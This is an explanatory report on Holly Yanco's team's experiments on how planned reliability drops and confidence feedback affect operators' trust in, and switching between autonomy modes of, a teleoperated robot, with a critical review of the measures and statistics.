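# Holly Yanco's experiments on robot reliability and operators' trust

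## What was known about trust in automation, and how the robot experiments were set up

Holly Yanco is a professor of computer science at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and directs the New England Robotics Validation and Experimentation Center there. Two linked grants from the US National Science Foundation, one to Yanco and one to Aaron Steinfeld of Carnegie Mellon University, paid for a project on how people come to trust or distrust the robots they operate. According to the award summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the team wanted to measure a user's trust numerically and build a model that could estimate it in real time, so that a robot could adjust its behaviour. Munjal Desai carried out the experiments as a doctoral student at Lowell.

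Trust here means the operator's attitude that the robot will do its task correctly. It differs from use, since an operator may distrust a robot's autonomy but leave it on because steering by hand would be worse. How the operator uses automation is called control allocation. In a plant, this is how the operator divides the work between manual and automatic control. With these robots, it is how the operator divides a run between the autonomy modes, and when they switch. People can trust automation too much or too little. In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018) mention pilots whose incident reports attribute their failure to monitor an autopilot to excessive trust, and operators who distrust a device that regulations require and quietly disable it.

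### Trust and use in plants and cockpits

Most of the research on trust in machines before this project concerned industrial plants and aircraft. When an automatic controller takes over a task, the person who used to do it becomes a supervisor, who watches and steps in if the automation fails. Supervisors lose manual skill and vigilance over time, so they may be poorly prepared to take over. Sheridan and Verplank wrote in 1978 that maintaining an appropriate level of trust was one of the supervisor's duties. According to Yanco, Desai and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Developing Trust Models for Intelligent Systems*, Muir was the first researcher to investigate how trust affects control allocation, in a 1989 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. Muir claimed that people use automation in direct proportion to their trust in it.

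Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, reported two experiments in which operators of a simulated process plant rated their trust in the automation and chose between automatic and manual control. Trust had a high positive correlation with use, and operators did the job by hand when they distrusted the automation. They also monitored trusted automation less. Their ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to independent components.

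Lee and Moray found in 1991 that operators did not always change how much they used automation when their trust in it changed. They explained that operators tend to choose automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence in manual control, and manual control when the reverse is true. Two people with equal trust in a controller can therefore make opposite choices, and one person can stop using the automation without losing trust in it, if getting better at the manual task raises their self-confidence.

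Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested the idea in four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. A time series model, which relates present behaviour to earlier values as well as current ones, combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias for or against automation. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the plant's three automatic controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but the model needed a lot of data from each person. In one of Lee and Moray's experiments, every participant operated the plant for four hours, in 28 trials of six minutes.

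Neither result has held up in every later study. Lewis and colleagues cite later work on a more highly automated system that did not reproduce the comparison of trust with self-confidence. In that work, trust varied with properties of the system, such as false diagnoses, while self-confidence varied with the operator's own traits and history. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2021 replication of Muir and Moray's plant experiment as failed. In the replication, dependability best predicted the overall trust rating, whereas Muir and Moray had pointed to faith, and participants used automatic control more than in the original. These differences do not by themselves overturn the link between trust and use, but they are a reason not to treat the 1996 results as settled.

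The plant experiments also showed that operators do not change control allocation at once when their trust or self-confidence changes, as Moray and Inagaki noted in 1999. Yanco's team calls this lag inertia. Trust also takes time to fall after a machine fails. In Lee's first experiment, the effect of a fault spread over several trials. Lewis and colleagues recount that with continual faults, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then recovered gradually while the faults continued. Inertia is dangerous even when an operator's trust is well judged, because the failing automation stays in control during the delay.

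Research with pilots suggested that experience was another influence. Riley compared commercial pilots with undergraduates in 1996 and found that they allocated control in much the same way, except that the pilots relied on automation more. Riley suspected that this was because the pilots had used autopilots for years. A 2002 report by Prinzel also contained hints that the timing of a change in reliability could be critical. Few experiments had investigated this, and it became the main question in the robot studies.

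### Why remote robots looked different

Yanco's group began by looking to this older research for guidance. In 2009, Desai, Kristen Stubbs, Steinfeld and Yanco presented a workshop paper, *Creating Trustworthy Robots: Lessons and Inspirations from Automated Systems*. A related survey, which Yanco describes briefly in the lecture slides *Designing Robots for Humans*, collected 176 online responses about six ways of parking a car. In some a person parked the car, and in others the car parked itself. Two of the six differed only in whether the owner could override the car. Of the respondents, 97.7% had driven before. A survey of this kind can show what people think of autonomy in the abstract, but not how they use a machine while it is making mistakes.

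In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) wrote that they believed the methods for measuring and modelling trust in industrial plants had to be changed before they would be useful for robots. The 2016 chapter explains why at greater length. Plants are structured places that their operators know, while a search-and-rescue robot, the team's model case, works in unmapped rubble. Its sensors are noisy and often fail, so its automatic behaviours are less reliable than those in most plant experiments. The operator may be a few hundred feet away and has to judge the surroundings from video and range readings. Commands and images are delayed by a few hundred milliseconds on the ground and by minutes for a rover on Mars.

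Operating a robot from a distance can by itself cause serious errors. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator drove a robot through a panel of Plexiglas, which is hard to see in a camera image. Someone standing beside the robot would have been much more likely to notice the panel.

Plant experiments also usually offered full automation or full manual control, whereas many robots have intermediate modes in which the person and the machine both contribute to the steering. Remote driving is so demanding that operators sometimes stop switching modes altogether, as Baker and Yanco had observed in 2004. An operator who is too busy to switch might therefore appear to trust or distrust the automation. Most of the earlier experiments also used abstract tasks or low-fidelity simulations in which little was at stake. The team concluded that it needed a real robot, a hard driving task and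 something for the participant to lose.

### The robot and the course

The robot was an ATRV-JR, a wheeled research platform made by iRobot. It had a laser rangefinder at each end, a front camera that the operator could pan and tilt, and a rear camera. The participant drove the robot with a gamepad. The front camera's video filled the centre of the screen, with the rear view above it to the right, mirrored as in a car. A map on the left showed the robot's position, and the laser distances appeared below the video. Two lines extended from a picture of the robot. The grey line showed the direction and speed the participant was requesting, and the blue line showed the direction and speed the robot was aiming for.

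The course was in a hallway of a public building. It was about 18.3 metres long and 2.4 metres wide, with five boxes placed roughly 2.7 metres apart. Each box left a gap of 0.9 metres on either side, and the robot was about 0.7 metres wide, so it had 10 centimetres of clearance on each side when centred in a gap. People walked through the hallway during the experiments, and a researcher stayed with the robot and could ask them to keep clear.

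Participants had to guide the robot between the boxes along a set path of about 61 metres, up and down the hallway. The team drew five paths, each with three U-turns and three crossings from one side of the course to the other, and gave them to participants in random order. The robot's top speed was about 0.12 metres per second, far below walking pace, so a faultless run would take a little under eight and a half minutes.

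Text labels on the boxes marked the route as left, right or U-turn. The team padded the words with extra characters so that participants had to read the labels rather than recognise their shapes. White labels applied to the first half of the run and black ones to the second, which kept drivers from circling endlessly. Each box also had a barcode in reflective tape. The experimenters told participants that the robot read the barcodes with its laser, but sometimes misread one and would then pass the next box on the wrong side. In fact the robot could not read the barcodes consistently. It followed a stored route using its known position and displayed a fake reading on the screen at about 0.9 metres, roughly the distance from which a person could read the text label in the video.

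This pretence let the researchers give every participant the same errors at planned points, while still giving the operator a fair chance to catch them. At top speed the robot needs about seven and a half seconds to cover 0.9 metres, which is long enough for an attentive operator to compare the displayed reading with the label and take over.

### Two modes of driving

In the fully autonomous mode, the robot followed its own path and ignored the participant's steering. Its obstacle avoidance kept it from hitting anything, so its only failures in this mode were wrong turns. In the robot-assisted mode, the participant did much of the steering with the robot's help and could easily override it. *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (2012), a short paper by Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues on data from the same project, calls this the shared mode.

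The team chose a robot-assisted mode over pure manual driving as the second mode because manual driving would have given participants no information about the robot's planned direction. In the robot-assisted mode, the blue line still showed that direction, so participants who had left full autonomy after a wrong turn could see whether the robot had begun to choose correctly again. Both modes had the same top speed. Neither mode was active at the start of a run, so participants had to pick one, and they could then switch as often as they liked. The experimenters told them that neither mode carried a benefit or a penalty in itself.

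Participants had other tasks besides driving. They had to use the camera to find four "victims", which were text labels hung on the walls at heights between 0.8 and 1.8 metres, and report each one once. They also had to press a button whenever either of two on-screen bars, representing carbon dioxide and temperature, rose above its threshold and turned red. The readings were fictitious, but participants weren't told this. The extra tasks were meant to keep them busy enough that handing the steering to the robot would be a relief.

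### The planned failures

A reliability drop was a stretch, about a third of the course, in which the autonomous robot passed boxes on the wrong side. On a path of 61 metres that comes to some 20 metres, or just under three minutes at full speed. The team used four schedules:

| Pattern | Reliability of the fully autonomous mode |
|---|---|
| A | High throughout |
| B | High at the start, then an early drop |
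| C | Drop in the middle |
| D | Late drop |

The robot worked properly at the start of every pattern. Even in pattern B, where reliability dropped early, the drop followed a reliable start, so the experiments did not test a robot that fails from its first move. Before driving the four patterns, each participant had also completed two practice runs on a course half as long, one in each mode, and a full baseline run under pattern A. The order of the four patterns was counterbalanced, or varied between participants, so that practice and fatigue would not favour any one of them. Each participant therefore drove pattern A twice in five full runs.

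Every participant in an experiment experienced all four reliability patterns, so the team could compare the effects of timing within the same people. To study other influences, such as a poorer view of the robot's surroundings, the team ran separate experiments and compared them with a baseline experiment in which only reliability changed. Those comparisons involve different groups, and differences between the participants can make the effects of these influences harder to isolate.

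### What a wrong turn cost

Participants could earn up to $30 in gift cards. Ten dollars were guaranteed, up to ten more depended on the average score over the five runs, and the last ten rewarded speed. Each run had a score between 0 and 100. Every box passed on the wrong side took away 20 points, whichever mode the robot was in, and every missed victim took away 10. The slides by Yanco also list the number of objects hit among the things that counted. Wrong turns added time as well, at a rising rate:

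| Wrong turns in the run | Points lost so far | Seconds added for this turn | Seconds added so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| 4 | 80 | 240 | 420 |

The first mistake added no time, so that participants had a chance to notice that reliability had fallen. Participants who scored at least 50 earned the full $10 speed bonus if their average time was under 11 minutes 45 seconds, or $5 if it was between that and 15 minutes.

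An operator who leaves the robot in the fully autonomous mode through four wrong turns, but does everything else perfectly, scores 20. The speed bonus requires 50, which is already out of reach at the third wrong turn. The added 420 seconds also make the run too slow for the bonus, since they lengthen even the fastest possible run from about eight and a half minutes to nearly fifteen and a half. After each run, the experimenters told participants what that run alone would have earned. The final payment averaged all five runs, however, so a single bad run lowered it without eliminating the bonus.

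It is less clear how much participants knew about these rules. According to Yanco and colleagues, they were told which factors affected the score and that wrong turns carried a heavy penalty, but not the formula or the specific amounts. Kaniarasu and colleagues describe audio messages, played right after each wrong turn, that gave the running count of wrong turns and their penalties. Participants may have learned the amounts only as the wrong turns accumulated, but this is not clear from either text. Because of the messages, operators did not have to notice each failure unaided, and some of their reaction may have been to the warning and the penalty rather than to the robot's behaviour.

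Under the payment scheme, the best strategy is to use the fully autonomous mode for all of pattern A and about two thirds of patterns B, C and D, and the robot-assisted mode for the remaining third. While the robot is reliable, full autonomy is no slower, avoids collisions in the narrow gaps and leaves the operator free to look for victims and watch the bars. When reliability drops, it makes expensive errors, so the operator should steer. Knowing the best strategy let the team judge how well operators allocated control, as well as how much autonomy they used.

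Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios forced participants to use autonomy. When the task pushes everyone towards one mode, people who trust the robot and people who do not may drive in much the same way. A weak link between trust and use is then harder to interpret than it would be in a task where either mode served equally well.

### Measuring trust and workload

Before driving, participants answered questions about their age, their familiarity with similar technology and their willingness to take risks. After every run, they rated their own performance and the robot's, and estimated how likely they were to miss out on the payment. They then filled in two existing trust questionnaires. This report calls the trust measured by these two questionnaires post-run trust.

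One of the two trust scales was Muir's, from the plant research. Muir had based an account of trust in machines on theories of trust between people, including Barber's, in which trust means expecting persistence, technical competence and a sense of responsibility from the other party. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the second scale in 2000. They looked for clusters among the words people associate with trust and derived a 12-item scale from them. Lewis and colleagues count it as one of only three measures of trust in automation that had been systematically developed and validated, at a time when many researchers wrote a few questions of their own for each study. Using both scales let the team compare its results with the plant research and check one scale against the other.

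Participants also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that measures workload, or the mental effort a task takes. It helps distinguish operators who leave the robot in charge because they trust it from those who do so because they have no attention to spare.

A questionnaire at the end of a run is poorly suited to studying when trust changes, because it yields a single rating for a run in which the robot may have worked, failed and recovered. People also tend to remember beginnings and endings best. A full questionnaire during the drive would have disrupted the task. In some later experiments, the team removed the carbon dioxide and temperature bars and asked operators every 25 seconds whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The area under the resulting trust curve gave a score for the whole run.

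## The 2012 experiment: reliability drops and switching between modes

Desai and colleagues presented the first experiment with this set-up at the ACM/IEEE conference on human-robot interaction in March 2012. They studied how a drop in reliability changes operators' trust and use of autonomy, and whether the timing of the drop matters. They measured trust only after a run, since they had not yet begun asking about it during the drive.

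According to the abstract, the drops affected trust, the frequency and timing of mode switches, and participants' ratings of their own performance. Later papers give the direction and size of some of these effects.

### Trust after the run

According to Lewis and colleagues, post-run trust fell most when reliability dropped in the middle or at the end of the run. Recency could explain this, because after an early drop the robot drove correctly for several minutes before the participant filled in the questionnaire, whereas a late drop was still fresh. The tendency to remember both beginnings and endings fits the result less well, because it would make a drop in the middle the easiest to forget. Yanco warns that such memory effects can mask the influence of timing in post-run questionnaires, and in the 2013 experiment early drops did the most harm to trust measured during the run. The 2012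 result therefore applies to operators' trust at the end of the run, which may differ from how far their trust fell while the robot was failing.

Members of the team saw a similar fall in a smaller experiment, in which the robot gave advice and the person did all the driving. Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2013), in *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, had 12 people steer a small robot through a maze of one-way arrows while walking beside it. A tablet on the robot showed recommended directions, which an experimenter secretly chose. Everyone had one run with good advice, two with bad advice (a needlessly long route in one, a dead end or a loop in the other) and a last run with good advice. Trust ratings fell in the bad runs and recovered in the last one. Several people gave the top rating of 10 after the first run, but nobody did after any later run. The fall was not statistically significant,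 so it could plausibly be due to chance and is only weak evidence.

### What predicted trust

Desai and colleagues also used regression analysis to estimate how well each of several factors describing the robot, the person and the scenario predicted trust when the others were held constant. They concluded that participants' trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. In Muir and Moray's plant experiments, by contrast, trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed.

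The result suggests that operators' actions predict their trust ratings better than the robot's performance does. It doesn't establish that those actions caused their trust, since distrust of the robot could also lead an operator to take over more often.

The experiment also allowed little variation in the robot's performance. Patterns B, C and D had drops of the same length, so they differed in when the robot failed but hardly in how much. Participants, however, were free to drive very differently from one another. A factor that barely varies can't predict much, even if people care about it a great deal. The two kinds of factor are also hard to separate, because the number of wrong turns in the fully autonomous mode depended both on the robot making mistakes and on the operator leaving it in charge.

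Participants may not have separated their own performance from the robot's. Their ratings of their own performance changed with the robot's reliability, even though they did not cause the planned failures. This makes some sense, since they lost points for a wrong turn in either mode. An operator who failed to catch the robot's mistake lost money partly through inattention.

### How often operators switched

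In the main study, reliability drops in the middle of the run led to more mode switches, and operators took twice as long to leave autonomous mode as they did when the drop came early. Kaniarasu and colleagues cite both results in their reanalysis of the data, which looked for signs of lost trust that a robot could detect without interrupting the operator with questions. They left out pattern A and sorted the switches in the other patterns by whether they were prompted by a warning, the audio message played after each wrong turn.

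| Pattern | Switches without a warning | Switches after a warning | Total | Share after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (early drop) | 114 | 11 | 125 | 8.8% |
| C (middle drop) | 164 | 17 | 181 | 9.4% |
| D (late drop) | 83 | 11 | 94 | 11.7% |
| All three | 361 | 39 | 400 | 9.8% |

Every participant drove all three patterns, so the totals are comparable. Operators switched about 45% more often with a middle drop than with an early one, and nearly twice as often as with a late one. The design may partly explain the low total for late drops, since the best strategy is to leave autonomy when reliability drops and return when it recovers, and a late drop leaves little time to return. That can't explain the difference between early and middle drops, because the best strategy for both is to leave once and return once. Kaniarasu and colleagues don't give the number of participants, so it is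 unclear whether most operators switched a few times or a few operators account for much of the total.

Only about one switch in ten followed a warning. Operators could also switch because they saw on the screen that the robot had misread a box, before it went the wrong way, or because they wanted to hand over the steering while they looked for victims. Returns to autonomy also count as switches. The share of switches that followed a warning was slightly higher for late drops, but two fewer such switches would have nearly eliminated the difference.

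### Two measures of the operator's response

Kaniarasu and colleagues proposed two behavioural measures. The time between events is the time from one warning to the next or, if the operator switches after a warning, from the latest warning to the switch. The number of prior warnings is how many warnings the operator has had since the last switch.

Suppose the robot takes wrong turns 200 and 240 seconds into a run, and the operator takes over at 250 seconds. The time between events for that switch is 10 seconds, and the number of prior warnings is two. An operator who ignores warnings for minutes but reacts promptly to the last one will therefore still have a short time between events, although the number of prior warnings will reflect the earlier delay.

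For the analysis of warned switches, the researchers dropped any case in which the operator had made another turn between the warning and the switch, because the warning would have referred to the earlier turn. They then correlated the two measures with each other, with post-run trust on the scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, and with the share of the run spent in full autonomy. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The number of prior warnings had three significant correlations:

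| Number of prior warnings compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Time between the latest warning and the switch | 0.475 |
| Post-run trust | −0.40 |
| Share of the run in full autonomy | 0.42 |

Operators who had accumulated more warnings responded more slowly to the latest one, trusted the robot less and used autonomy more. These correlations are moderate. Based on their squares, the number of warnings shares 23% of its variance with response time, 16% with trust and 18% with autonomy use.

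Kaniarasu and colleagues compare the slow responses to how people stop paying attention to an alarm that keeps going off. But the slowness may have come first, since an operator who is slow to take over, perhaps because of the other tasks, will receive more warnings.

The 2012 experiment found no significant correlation between response time and trust. The argument that response time is a sign of lost trust therefore depends mostly on its association with the number of warnings, which is the better supported measure.

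There is also some doubt about the trust scale. Lewis and colleagues think it may measure a person's overall readiness to trust automation more than their trust in a particular system, because its items refer to automation in general. They cite a later study in which changes in reliability affected ratings on other trust scales but not on this one. If they are right, the correlation of −0.40 may partly reflect what sort of people accumulated warnings, as well as how the warnings affected their trust in this robot.

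### Less trust but more autonomy

If people use a machine because they trust it, operators who had more warnings and less trust should have used autonomy less. Kaniarasu and colleagues guess that people facing a robot that keeps failing can't tell its failures from their own, and so settle for the easier way of driving. This fits the regression result, since operators who confuse the two might well base their trust on their own behavior. But Kaniarasu and colleagues did not test this guess, and their two measures don't show whom an operator blamed for a wrong turn.

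A simpler explanation is that the planned failures happened in the fully autonomous mode. Operators who stayed in that mode through a reliability drop passed more boxes on the wrong side and heard more warnings. On this account, the warnings, or the failures and lost points that came with them, led these operators to give the robot a lower trust rating. This would explain why warnings correlated with both autonomy use and trust, without assuming that operators were confused about blame.

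Some of these operators may also have known that the robot was unreliable and still preferred it to steering through narrow gaps themselves. This is consistent with Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence, because an operator with little trust in the robot may have even less confidence in their own driving. The heavy load of other tasks would also give operators a reason to leave the driving to the robot.

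### Were operators slower or faster after an early drop?

Kaniarasu and colleagues also compared the warned switches by pattern and by whether the operator was going into or out of autonomy. The time between events was significantly longer for one combination, which they label "Auto-B", than for the rest. They take this to show that people were slower to recognise a drop near the start of the run. There were also more prior warnings with early drops than with middle or late ones.

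This appears to contradict the main study, in which operators left autonomy twice as fast after early drops as after middle ones. Kaniarasu and colleagues see the two analyses as agreeing because early drops differ from the others in both, but the differences are in opposite directions.

The two analyses probably measured different things. The main study compared switches away from autonomy, apparently including the great majority that no warning had prompted, while the reanalysis covered only switches that followed a warning. An operator who noticed a misread box and took over before the robot reached the next one would count as fast in the main study but would be missing from the reanalysis. If most operators were still alert when early drops occurred, the quick ones would have left autonomy without a warning, and only the slower ones would have been warned. Operators as a group could then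 be faster after early drops even though the warned ones were slower.

The starting point also matters, because the time between events runs from the latest warning, whereas a measure of how long operators take to leave a failing robot would naturally run from when reliability starts to drop. This difference alone can't settle the question, because the number of prior warnings does capture earlier delays and was also highest for early drops.

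The label "Auto-B" is ambiguous. The researchers' interpretation makes sense if "Auto" is the mode operators were leaving. If it is the mode they were entering, the slow switches were returns to autonomy. Every switch resets the count of warnings, so a return to autonomy after a warning would normally follow a wrong turn in the robot-assisted mode. On this reading, operators who had just made a wrong turn while steering hesitated longest before handing control to a robot that had failed early on. That would fit a lasting loss of trust and would not contradict the main study's finding about switches away from autonomy. The higher number of prior warnings would still need another explanation, because that result combines switches in both directions.

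### How much the warned switches can support

There were only 39 warned switches, and the researchers seem to have tested fewer. The reported degrees of freedom, which depend on sample size, imply about 32 switches across six combinations of pattern and direction, an average of about five per combination. One or two unusually slow operators could therefore have produced the result for "Auto-B". Several switches may also have come from the same person, but the degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers treated them as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

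Even if all 32 were independent, the correlations would be imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with trust would run from about −0.66 to −0.06, or from a strong relationship to almost none.

The number of tests is another problem. Two analyses with three effects each and six possible correlations among four variables make 12 tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be about 46%. Kaniarasu and colleagues report five significant results, and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so the results are probably not all noise. But the researchers describe no correction for multiple tests, and the tests overlap because they use the same few switches, so any single result could easily fail to reappear in new data.

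They also mention a marginal tendency towards longer response times with early drops, which a quick power calculation suggested would become significant with a few more samples. Such a calculation assumes that the difference in the sample is the true one, so it adds no evidence that the difference exists.

The measures are of limited use as live signals. They apply only to switches that follow a warning, and nine out of ten did not. They also require something to recognise each wrong turn as it happens. This was easy in the experiment because the researchers had planned the robot's mistakes and knew the correct path. A robot that really misreads a sign usually doesn't detect its mistake, so it couldn't start timing or count the warning without help from another sensor or a person.

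## The 2013 experiment: trust measured during the run, and signals of the robot's confidence

In the next experiment, the team asked operators about their trust while they were driving. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues pointed out that a rating after the run hides changes along the way and favours first and last impressions (the primacy-recency effect). They added that it is poorly suited to detecting inertia, because a delay shows up only in a series of measurements. Lewis and colleagues think such a rating may be enough when a machine errs at a fixed rate and the researcher wants to know how that rate affects trust, but not for following trust from moment to moment.

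The experiment was designed to examine how the timing of a reliability drop affects trust during the run, and to test confidence feedback, an on-screen signal of the robot's confidence in its own readings.

### A question every 25 seconds

Every 25 seconds, when prompted, operators reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. A run took at least 508 seconds, so each operator answered about 20 times per run and about 100 times over five runs. At top speed the robot covered three metres between prompts, slightly more than the distance between two boxes, so operators got about one prompt per box and six or seven during a reliability drop.

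The team counted a rise as +1, a fall as −1 and no change as 0, and plotted the running total over time. The area under the trust curve, or AUTC, is the score for the whole run. Here are two invented operators who each answer eight times:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator's answer | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Running total | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
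| Second operator's answer | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both operators' running totals end where they started, but summed over the run they come to −15 for the first operator, who distrusted the robot for most of the run, and +15 for the second.

In the slides, Yanco plots the AUTC from 0 to 100 but gives no formula. The simplest way to get such a scale would be to set the lowest possible sum to 0 and the highest to 100. With eight answers, the sums can range from −36 to +36, so the first operator would score about 29, the second about 71, and someone whose trust never changed would score 50. Some adjustment like this is necessary because slower drivers answer more prompts and can build up larger sums. But other formulas would also produce a scale from 0 to 100, so the plotted scores can't be converted back into numbers of rises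 and falls.

The answers record only the direction of each change, so a slight doubt and a complete loss of confidence both count as −1. The curve also starts from zero whether or not the operator trusted the robot at the start of the run.

Asking about trust every 25 seconds may also affect it, because each question reminds operators that the robot could be wrong, and they may watch it more closely as a result. A question with three possible answers still interrupts the driving, though less than a full questionnaire would. Comparing these operators with those in the 2012 experiment, who had no prompts, would not isolate the effect of the questions, because the team removed the carbon dioxide and temperature bars when it added them. Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, used a slider that people could move whenever they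 liked. This is less intrusive, but researchers then have to work out what a long gap between ratings means.

### Early failures and slow recovery

Desai and colleagues found that early drops in reliability reduced operators' trust in the robot during the run, but that post-run ratings did not show this loss. According to the team's 2016 chapter, early drops had a more immediate effect on trust and also slowed its recovery, so the effect lasted for the rest of the run. In the 2012 experiment, post-run trust had fallen most after middle and late drops, so a designer who relied on the questionnaires alone would have concluded that early failures matter least.

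Yanco attributes the masking to the primacy-recency effect, but it can happen even when operators remember the run accurately. The two operators in the table have equal trust at the end, so an accurate questionnaire about their trust at that moment would score them the same. Likewise, an operator who loses trust early and regains it can remember the loss and still rate the robot well at the end.

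This simpler explanation works only if trust recovered. If an early drop affected trust throughout the run, according to the 2016 chapter, operators still trusted the robot less at the end, and a sensitive questionnaire should have detected that. A problem with operators' memory or with the questionnaire itself would then be a more likely explanation. The last points of the trust curves could help show whether trust recovered, since low trust at the end of the run followed by a high rating on Muir's scale would point to a problem with the rating.

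The AUTC also gives earlier answers more weight. Each answer remains in the running total until the end of the run, so in a run of 20 prompts the first answer counts 20 times and the last only once. Suppose an operator reports a fall in trust at four prompts in a row and no change at the others. The operator finishes four points down whenever the falls come, but the running totals add up to −62 if they come at prompts 4 to 7 and −14 if they come at prompts 16 to 19.

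The difference between −62 and −14 reflects how much more of the first run the operator spent with reduced trust. But a low AUTC after an early drop does not show that people react more strongly to early failures than to late ones. Showing that would require comparing the answers operators gave during and just after each drop. The score also depends heavily on recovery. Four falls followed directly by four rises add up to −16 wherever they occur in the run, so timing matters mainly when trust does not recover. The claim that early drops slow recovery is therefore the more informative half of the timing result. It rests mostly on comparing early drops with middle ones, since a late drop leaves hardly any time to recover.

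The repeated answers also showed inertia in trust, which lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability. In the project report on Grantome, the team seems to contradict this by writing that failures had a "direct and immediate influence" on trust. The two findings are compatible if trust starts to fall at the first failure but takes several more to reach its lowest point. Participants answered only one question per box, so "immediate" can't mean much faster than 25 seconds.

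Some of this delay is reasonable. Participants knew that the robot sometimes misread a barcode, so one misreading was weak evidence that its reliability had dropped. An operator may sensibly wait for a second or third before losing trust, although each uncorrected misreading takes 20 points off the score. The same caution would delay the return of trust once the robot is reading correctly again.

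### What the confidence signal changed

To test confidence feedback, the team compared 12 people who drove without it and 16 who drove with it. Each group had equal numbers of men and women. Of the 16, eight had "semantic" feedback and eight had "non-semantic". The names suggest that people could understand the semantic display at a glance but had to learn what the non-semantic one meant. The signal appears, from the 2016 chapter, to have had three levels: low confidence, medium confidence and working as intended.

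The robot did not read the barcodes itself, so the experimenters must have staged its confidence signals along with its mistakes. The experiment showed how people respond to a robot that seemed able to signal when it was likely to be wrong. Building such a robot is a separate problem, and one that signaled high confidence when it was wrong could have the opposite effect on its operator.

The 2016 chapter gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Apart from the result for trust, all the differences in this table were statistically significant:

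| Outcome | With confidence feedback |
|---|---|
| Control allocation | Closer to the best strategy |
| Wrong turns | Fewer |
| Objects hit | Fewer |
| Time | Shorter |
| Operators' rating of their own performance | Higher |
| Mode switches | More |
| Workload | Higher |
| Trust | No significant difference |

The team thinks operators made fewer mistakes and finished sooner because they switched modes "aggressively" when the signal changed and supervised the robot more closely, and so used each mode at better times. This took more mental effort. Operators had one more thing to watch, and the team suspects that the extra switching was itself tiring.

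Desai and colleagues conclude that the feedback changed control allocation independently of trust. This is one of the project's more useful results, because it means a designer can improve how people use a robot without first changing their attitude to it. It also makes sense from the operator's point of view, just as a driver can act on a low fuel warning without trusting the car any more or less.

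The team suspects that the signal did not raise trust because it never gave a reason for the robot's mistakes. People often assume that feedback raises trust by helping operators understand how a machine works. The 2016 chapter gives the example of a robot that can't read labels accurately from certain angles. An operator who knew this could predict when the robot would have trouble and understand why its confidence fell. The signal was also mostly bad news, since at best it indicated that the robot was working as it should.

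Yanco advises designers to give feedback only when the robot is failing. The advice follows from the rise in workload, but the experiment did not test it, because no group saw the signal only during failures. Such a signal might also make it harder to know when to return to full autonomy, since operators would have to infer from its disappearance that the robot had recovered. The suggestion that explanations would have a more lasting effect than a confidence level was also untested and was proposed for later work.

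### The two groups differed in age

In her slides, Yanco calls the group without feedback "Dynamic Reliability" (DR), but the 2016 chapter uses that name for the original experiment with the carbon dioxide and temperature bars. The chapter compares the feedback group with a separate "Real-Time Trust" (RT) experiment. The 12 people in the slides were almost certainly the RT group, because Yanco lists trust reports among the operators' tasks and plots an AUTC, which could not have come from the original experiment, where operators did not rate their trust while driving. This matters for the workload result because a comparison with the original experiment would have involved groups with different tasks as well as different displays.

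The participants' ages are a bigger problem. People without feedback averaged 37.4 years old (standard deviation 16.3), while those with feedback averaged 22.2 (standard deviation 4.0). Random assignment from a single pool would produce a gap this wide only about once in a hundred times.

The team's findings suggest that age would bias the comparison in favour of feedback. Older operators switched modes less often and were more likely to allocate control poorly and to perform poorly. A group 15 years younger should therefore switch more and drive better even without a confidence signal. The team attributes these same differences to feedback.

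Age does not explain all the results. The team thought that older operators' reluctance to switch could increase their workload, so the younger group should have found the task easier, yet its workload was higher. Age also would not explain why operators switched in response to changes in the signal. If their switches clustered just after those changes, that would be stronger evidence for an effect of feedback than any difference between the group averages. Adjusting for age statistically would help little, because almost everyone who had feedback was young and there were few people of similar age without feedback to compare them with.

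### Did trust really stay the same?

The experiment found no significant difference in trust, but this is only weak evidence that feedback had no effect. With groups of 12 and 16 and one average score per person, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. If feedback had raised or lowered trust by half that much, the experiment would probably have missed it. The comparison between the semantic and non-semantic displays had eight people per group, so the difference would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

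The project report on Grantome contradicts the paper, listing as a discovery that status feedback "can improve trust of a robot system but increases operator workload". The records of both linked grants contain the same text, so the second copy adds no support. The paper deserves more weight because it concerns a specific experiment, and Yanco's slides and the 2016 chapter also report that trust did not increase. The grant report covers 19 papers and does not name the study behind its claim. Lewis and colleagues say the experiments confirmed the "contribution of transparency in the form of confidence feedback", but they don't specify what it contributed to.

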